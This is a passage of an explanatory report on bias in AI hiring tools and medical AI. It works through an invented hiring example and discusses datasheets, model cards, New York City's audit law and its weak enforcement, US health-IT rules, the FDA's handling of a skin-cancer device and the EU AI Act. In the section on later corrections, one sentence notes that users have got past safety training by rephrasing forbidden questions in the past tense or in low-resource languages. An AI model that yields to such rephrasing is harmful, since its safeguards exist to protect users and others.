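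Alternatively, the employer could set the cutoff at 75 for men and 65 for women, which exactly cancels the penalty. It would then interview 40 men and 40 women and miss 16 qualified people of each sex. Ten men would lose their interviews, six of them qualified, and ten women would gain them, seven of them qualified. The total number of mistakes would hardly change, but some would shift from women to men. If the employer could hold 90 interviews, it could keep the cutoff of 70 for men and lower it to 65 for women. No man would lose an interview, and the employer would pay for ten more interviews, three of them with unqualified women.

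But separate cutoffs may be illegal. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting scores or using different cutoffs on employment-related tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer therefore could not add 10 points to every woman's score instead. A hiring tool may well count as such a test. If so, an American employer might have to fix the tool itself, for instance by removing career breaks from its inputs.

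Human review avoids a fixed rule. Suppose an employer interviews everyone who scores 75 or more, which fills 60 places, and recruiters fill the other 20 from the 40 applicants who score between 65 and 74. The employer tells the recruiters how many qualified women and men the tool misses. If the recruiters read the applications carefully, they might choose 14 women, 13 of them qualified, and 6 men, 5 of them qualified. If they trust the scores instead, they will choose the 20 of these applicants who scored 70 or more, and the disclosure will have no effect.

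| Method | Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Qualified men missed | Qualified women missed | Unqualified people interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff | 50 | 30 | 10 | 23 | 13 |
| Sex column deleted | 46 | 34 | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| Separate cutoffs | 40 | 40 | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| Careful review | 46 | 34 | 11 | 18 | 9 |
| Review that trusts the scores | 50 | 30 | 10 | 23 | 13 |

Careful review produces the fewest mistakes here, but only because the example assumes that recruiters judge well. Real recruiters could share the prejudices of the people who made the original hiring decisions. Recruiters who chose women because of their sex could also break the law.

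The example also assumes that someone knows who is qualified. A real employer only finds out how well people work after hiring them, and its performance ratings may be biased too. Equal error rates measured against those ratings could hide unfair treatment.

### Datasheets, model cards and health data

An employer that buys a hiring tool needs to know about the gap before it can correct it. Researchers have proposed several documents to inform buyers of such gaps.

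Gebru and colleagues took the idea of a datasheet from electronics, where every component comes with a description of its properties and recommended uses. Their version has seven groups of questions, on why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it, how they cleaned and labeled it, what it is suitable for, how they distribute it, and who maintains it. The questions include which groups of people the dataset identifies, how many of each it contains, and what future users should know to avoid treating people unfairly. The creators of the hiring tool's training data could use a datasheet to warn that the labels were one employer's past decisions.

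The researchers revised the questions after trying them out with product teams at two large technology companies. Teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions grouped in their own section, so the researchers spread them among the others. They also reworded questions that people could answer with yes or no. They oppose automating the process because they want dataset creators to think about the answers and perhaps change how they collect the data.

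A datasheet can't reveal every problem. The people who write it may not know the sex or race of the people in the data, and can't foresee every use. Gebru and colleagues also point out that filling in a datasheet takes time and may expose a company to legal risk, which gives companies a reason to leave information out. Datasheets are still recommended, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says organizations should not admit any training dataset to their registries without one.

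*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed describing a finished model in a one- or two-page card with nine sections, including the model's intended uses, its decision cutoffs and its test results for each group. For the hiring tool, a card would give the share of qualified people it misses and the share of unqualified people it accepts. With one cutoff, the tool misses 20% of qualified men and 46% of qualified women, and accepts 20% of unqualified men and 6% of unqualified women. With separate cutoffs, it misses 32% of qualified people and accepts 12% of unqualified people in both groups. A tool that misses equal shares of qualified people in each group satisfies a definition of fairness called equality of opportunity. If it also accepts equal shares of unqualified people, it satisfies a stricter definition, equality of odds.

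A card should also report results for combinations of groups. As an example of why, Mitchell and colleagues cite Emma DeGraffenreid's failed 1976 lawsuit accusing General Motors of not hiring Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But all the secretaries were white, and all the Black factory workers were men.

One of their sample cards covers a program that detects toxic comments. The first version did badly on comments with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did much better after the developers worked on the bias. The card makes the improvement easy to see but didn't cause it, since users had already found the problem. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and recommend outside audits as well.

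Medicine has more specific guidance. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the recommendations of STANDING Together, an international project that consulted more than 350 people from 58 countries. Eighteen of the 29 recommendations are for people who create health datasets, and the other 11 are for people who use them to build or test AI.

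Users should decide in advance which groups the system might harm, report how well it works for each, and then look for problems in other groups. They should also disclose any use of a characteristic such as race, including through a proxy. Users of a skin-cancer classifier, for example, could name patients with dark skin as a group the system might harm and report how many of their cancers it finds, with a margin of error. If the dataset has too few such patients, the developers should say so and explain how they will deal with the consequences.

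The recommendations are voluntary unless a regulator or funder adopts them. Participants at the final meeting included an item if at least 70% of them voted for it. This shows that experts agree on the advice, but the process didn't test whether following it makes care fairer.

### Who has to act on the disclosure

Disclosure can shift work from the developer to people who are less able to do it. A small employer may not know what to do with two error rates, and a job applicant can't choose a different hiring tool.

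Supporters have some answers. Mitchell and colleagues hope that buyers will compare cards and that people harmed by a model will use them to seek remedies. They also intend a card to accompany a model only after careful review has found that the model's likely benefits outweigh its risks. STANDING Together also leaves part of the work with developers, because it requires an explanation of how they will deal with missing groups.

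Comparing cards helps only if buyers have alternatives and a reason to care. The employer in the example misses some good workers because of its tool but may never find out, and the women it rejects suffer most of the harm. Someone therefore needs a duty to correct the gap as well as publish it, and even a duty to publish helps only if companies comply.

### Are later corrections too shallow?

In June 2026, Biderman and colleagues criticized AI developers for training models on poorly selected data and patching their behavior afterwards, which they compared to filmmakers leaving mistakes to "fix in post". Such patches can be fragile. Users have got around safety training by rephrasing a forbidden question in the past tense or asking it in a language with little training data. After Google Photos labeled Black people as apes, Google spent years trying to fix the problem and eventually stopped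 the program from recognizing primates.

Biderman and colleagues want researchers to study how behavior develops during training. They hope to predict a model's biases before training finishes, then intervene during training, and eventually design training that gives the intended result. A developer who saw an unwanted bias growing could, for example, change the mix of data. Biderman and colleagues describe existing work on fairness as "largely diagnostic", and this criticism also applies to model cards, since a table of error rates doesn't explain what caused the errors.

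Their objection is weaker against a cutoff than against a patch to a chatbot, because a program applies the cutoff to every score and clever wording can't get around it. But a cutoff can become outdated. If next year's applicants have different backgrounds, or the company updates the tool, the penalty for women may no longer be 10 points. Alderman and colleagues recommend testing repeatedly because the groups at risk can change over time and between places.

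Employers and hospitals also have to make decisions now, before anyone can reliably predict a model's bias from its training data. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term corrections are often necessary and want to supplement them with research on training. Their argument is mainly about what researchers should study, and it isn't a reason for a hospital to hide or ignore a gap it has already measured.

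### Harm without a decision

Some harms don't come from any single decision. If an image generator draws nearly every scientist as a man, each picture may be harmless by itself, and no one has been denied a job. Görge and colleagues call such effects representational harms, meaning they reinforce demeaning attitudes towards a group.

Translation is another example. Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that Google Translate translated two Turkish sentences as "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". Across 50 occupations, it chose "he" in most cases and "she" in about a quarter, and the resulting harm can't be traced to any one translation.

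Developers can still measure such biases over many outputs and publish the results, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o's pictures. They can sometimes also correct them in use. For example, a translation program could offer both pronouns. But a picture of a scientist has to show someone, and a warning that the generator usually draws men doesn't change what people see. For stereotyped pictures and stories, the argument for waiting to deal with bias until a particular decision is therefore weak, and the case for changing the data or the model is stronger.

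### Rivals or complements?

Few of these researchers treat repairing data and dealing with bias openly as alternatives. Görge and colleagues recommend debiasing at every stage, from pretraining to deployment, and filtering the model's output. They list datasheets and careful selection among the measures for preventing bias in data. They also want developers to decide for each use which biases to reduce and which groups to protect, and to check whether the improvement is worth any loss of performance. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues similarly hold that remedies must suit the application.

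The two approaches can conflict when debiasing removes information that a later correction needs. An employer can't check error rates for women and men if it has deleted every record of sex. It can instead keep that information out of the tool and store it separately for audits. A similar problem arises when a developer edits a model that thousands of companies will use, because an association that harms one company's applicants may be useful to a historian. The case for correcting bias where a model is used is strongest for these general-purpose models. A hospital that trains a classifier for a single task has much less reason to leave a known fault in its data.

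Measuring bias in use can also show what needs repair. Alderman and colleagues describe a program for allocating health care that underestimated how ill Black patients were. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for medical need, but the health system had historically spent too little on Black patients. Separate cutoffs might have hidden the underestimate while the program continued to predict cost instead of need. Once researchers had found the bias, reformulating the program could reduce it.

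## Disclosure rules in practice: hiring audits and medical AI

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to make companies publish bias audits of commercial AI systems. Its law covers software used for hiring and promotion. US rules for medical AI and the EU's AI Act also require disclosure, but mainly to the hospitals and companies that use a system rather than to the public.

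### Which hiring tools need an audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend candidates, if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. The city's final rule narrows this to three situations: the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. An employer that gives a résumé score the same weight as an interview is therefore exempt, even if a competitor using the same software needs an audit. The law also doesn't apply when employers use software to search for people who haven't applied for a specific job, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

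An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year and must post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and which qualities it assesses. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of noncompliant use counts as a separate violation. These duties fall on the employer, not on the company that trained the model, and the auditor doesn't have to examine the training data.

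### Calculating the impact ratio

The main result of an audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants that the tool advances. In the city's example, a tool advances 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women. The rates are 48.0% for men and 47.0% for women, and dividing the women's rate by the men's gives women a ratio of 0.979. The auditor repeats the calculation for seven racial and ethnic groups and for each combination of race and sex, such as Black women, for a total of 23 ratios.

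US agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Under the city's guidance, an employer doesn't have to take any particular action after a bad result, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. The law therefore requires employers to measure and disclose bias, as supporters of openness want, but not to correct it.

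If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, rather than counting who advances. The table applies these methods to the invented hiring tool that scored women 10 points too low. The applicants were 100 men and 100 women, and their median score was about 65.

| What the auditor compares | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
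| Interviews, with a cutoff of 70 | 50% | 30% | 0.60 |
| Interviews, with a cutoff of 75 | 40% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Scores above the median | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Interviews, with separate cutoffs | 40% | 40% | 1.00 |

An employer that interviewed only applicants with 75 or more could publish the median-based ratio of 0.67, although its actual ratio was 0.50.

The ratio also doesn't account for who is qualified, so the audit wouldn't show that the tool missed a larger share of the qualified women than of the qualified men. A tool that chose 40 men carefully and 40 women at random would get a perfect score of 1.

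### 391 employers and 18 audits

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job applicant might. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites, LinkedIn profiles and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

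The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law. Some employers may not use such a tool, or may not give its output enough weight for the law to apply. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, sent their notices by email, or posted an audit where the students didn't find it. Still others may not have known about the law, or may have withheld an audit they should have published. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. The sample consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other employers.

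Some employers appear to hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market break the four-fifths rule. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed a report with low ratios from its website before the students began their search.

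Employers have a reason to withhold unfavorable audits. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, but a published audit could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs much more. If 40 of 100 tools had a low ratio, and employers published 5% of the bad audits and 20% of the good ones, the public would see 2 bad audits and 12 good ones. People might conclude that one tool in seven has a problem, when the real share is two in five.

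At least one employer told the researchers that, because of the law, it had stopped using its automated tools for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because no law requires the employer to disclose any bias among the people who now read the applications.

### What the published audits leave out

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, each covering one tool and one type of job, and 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. All these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together.

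The 53% can't be compared directly with the nine ratios out of 386, because it is a share of audits, not of individual ratios. An audit can contain 23 ratios, and one low ratio is enough to put it among the 53%. Ratios for small groups are also unstable. In the city's example, the tool advances 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.789. One more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

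Missing information is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several it was unknown for most of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results. If x applicants have no recorded group, a group's true selection rate lies between two limits:

selected / (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

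The lower limit is the ratio if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them all. The upper limit is the ratio if they all belong to the group and the tool advanced them all. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and there are 50 more applicants whose sex is unknown. The recorded ratio for women is 0.8, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. A ratio above 1 means that the tool favored women.

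Under these extreme assumptions, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the share fell to 28%. Employers can't fill in the missing data by guessing, because the city prohibits auditors from using inferred race or sex.

An employer with too little data of its own can rely on test data instead, and 16% of the audit reports did. The city sets no standards for test data, and some auditors used randomly generated scores, which contain no information about how the tool treats anyone. Employers can also pool their data, so the audit on a company's website may mostly describe how other companies used the tool, perhaps with different cutoffs and for different jobs.

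### Enforcement up to 2026

The city has relied on complaints to enforce the law, but applicants who don't know that an employer uses a tool have no reason to complain. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study in 2025.

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

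The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, in some cases, demonstrations of the tools. By November 2026, it had a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new research division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes algorithmic decisions as one of the department's priorities and advises companies to list their hiring tools. More vigorous enforcement would probably lead to more published audits, but they wouldn't be more informative unless the city also changed what they have to contain.

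### The model card as a medical rule

Hospitals often get predictive software, such as a program that estimates a patient's risk of a complication, as part of their electronic health-record system. Under a federal rule introduced in 2023, companies that supply such software with certified record systems must provide detailed "source attributes" describing how the developer built, trained and tested it. The attributes include how well the training data represents different demographic groups and what the developer did to make the output fair. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that the government calls these the "model card" requirements, so an idea that began as voluntary advice for AI developers had become a legal duty. The rule took effect at the start of 2025, Healthcare Dive reported.

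On December 22, 2025, the federal office for health technology, ASTP/ONC, published a proposal, known as HTI-5, to abolish the model card requirement. According to ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), it would also remove more than half of the other conditions for certifying health-record software. The law firm Reed Smith, in *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, reports that the office proposed this because nobody had shown that the cards were clinically useful and because the White House wanted less regulation of AI.

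The first reason points to a real gap in the evidence for disclosure. But the disclosure rule had been in force for less than a year, which left little time to study whether the cards improved care. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* advised developers not to remove the cards while HTI-5 was only a proposal.

### A skin-cancer device and darker skin

Medical devices that use AI also need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In January 2024, the agency authorized DermaSensor, a handheld device that measures how a skin lesion scatters light. It displays either "investigate further", which suggests sending the patient to a dermatologist, or "monitor". The device is for patients aged 40 and over, according to Practical Dermatology's *FDA Gives Nod to Marketing DermaSensor for Skin Lesion Evaluation* (2024). The FDA's authorization (2024)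 limits it to physicians without special training in skin cancer, who may use it as a second check on a lesion they already find suspicious, but not alone or to confirm a diagnosis.

The FDA also required the company to keep testing the device after launch in patients who represent the US population. These had to include groups, such as people with dark skin, that had contributed few melanomas to the original studies because the disease is rarer among them. In effect, the agency allowed the device to be sold while acknowledging that the evidence for some patients was limited.

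Results by skin type come from a 2023 conference presentation. According to OncoTherapy Network's *FDA clears non-invasive AI device for skin cancer detection*, 28% of the patients had skin types 4 to 6. The device detected 92% of the cancers in this group and 96% of those in types 1 to 3, with AUCs of 76.4% and 77.9%. The presenters also reported little difference in false alarms.

These gaps are much smaller than those of the research classifiers that Daneshjou and colleagues tested on photographs of dark skin. But the group with darker skin had only about 50 cancers, so 92% means the device missed four. If it had missed two more or two fewer, the figure would have been 88% or 96%. The group also combines type 4, a medium skin tone, with types 5 and 6, so a doctor with a very dark-skinned patient can't tell from these figures how well the device would work.

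More devices of this kind may follow. In March 2026, the FDA (2026) moved related devices for skin-cancer specialists from its strictest category into one with an easier route to market, subject to special controls.

### Repair before disclosure in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts most of the responsibility on developers. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which include hiring tools. Article 10 requires the data for training and testing these systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must look for biases that could endanger people's health, safety or basic rights or lead to discrimination, and take "appropriate" measures to prevent and reduce them. The Act sets no numerical limit on the remaining gap between groups.

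Article 13 requires developers to give the companies that use a system information about its accuracy and limitations. Where appropriate, this includes how well it works for particular groups and what data it learned from. An employer that buys a hiring tool would receive these details. Applicants would learn that the employer uses the tool, but the Act doesn't entitle them to the same figures. The EU requires developers to address bias but not to publish the results for each group. In New York, employers must publish a measure of bias, though they don't have to reduce it.

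None of this can be judged in practice yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety rules.

The amendment also makes it easier to test for bias. Measuring racial bias usually requires data on people's race, which EU privacy law specially protects, along with data on health and political opinions. The original Act allowed only developers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a new Article 4a extends this permission to developers and users of other AI systems and models.

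The permission is still meant to be exceptional. For high-risk systems, developers may use the data only when doing so is "strictly necessary" and synthetic or anonymized data would not be good enough. They must protect the data, restrict its reuse and delete it after correcting the bias. The EU's data-protection authorities had called for such strict limits in January 2026, the National Law Review reported.

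Article 4a could help prevent the gaps in data on applicants' race that weakened many of New York's audits. But the duty to delete the data may make repeated testing harder. A developer that corrects a bias this year and wants to check next year whether it has returned may have to collect data on people's race again.

### Does anyone act on the information?

Disclosure reduces bias only if somebody acts on it. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested a visual explanation of a model's bias, shown to people as they made parole decisions with the model's help. The researchers built a dataset from historically biased records and controlled the bias in it, so that they could separate the participants' own bias from bias in the data. The explanations made the decisions fairer.

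This result supports giving people information about bias while they are deciding. It supports New York's law less strongly, because the law puts the information on a careers page that the recruiter may never open. Recruiters and doctors may also respond differently from people making parole judgments in an experiment.

Disclosures aimed at applicants have a mixed record. Wright and colleagues cite a study in which equal-opportunity statements reduced the number of applications from minorities. In other research they cite, diversity statements encouraged minority applicants to reveal their background to employers, some of whom then discriminated against them. Audits might have a different effect, because they report figures about a tool, while these were general statements about an employer's values.

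Applicants would first have to find and understand the audits. Only 31% of the documents that the Cornell students thought might be audits were audits, and none of those explained the results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. An applicant who did find a worrying ratio might have to look for another job, because the law doesn't require employers to offer a different selection process.
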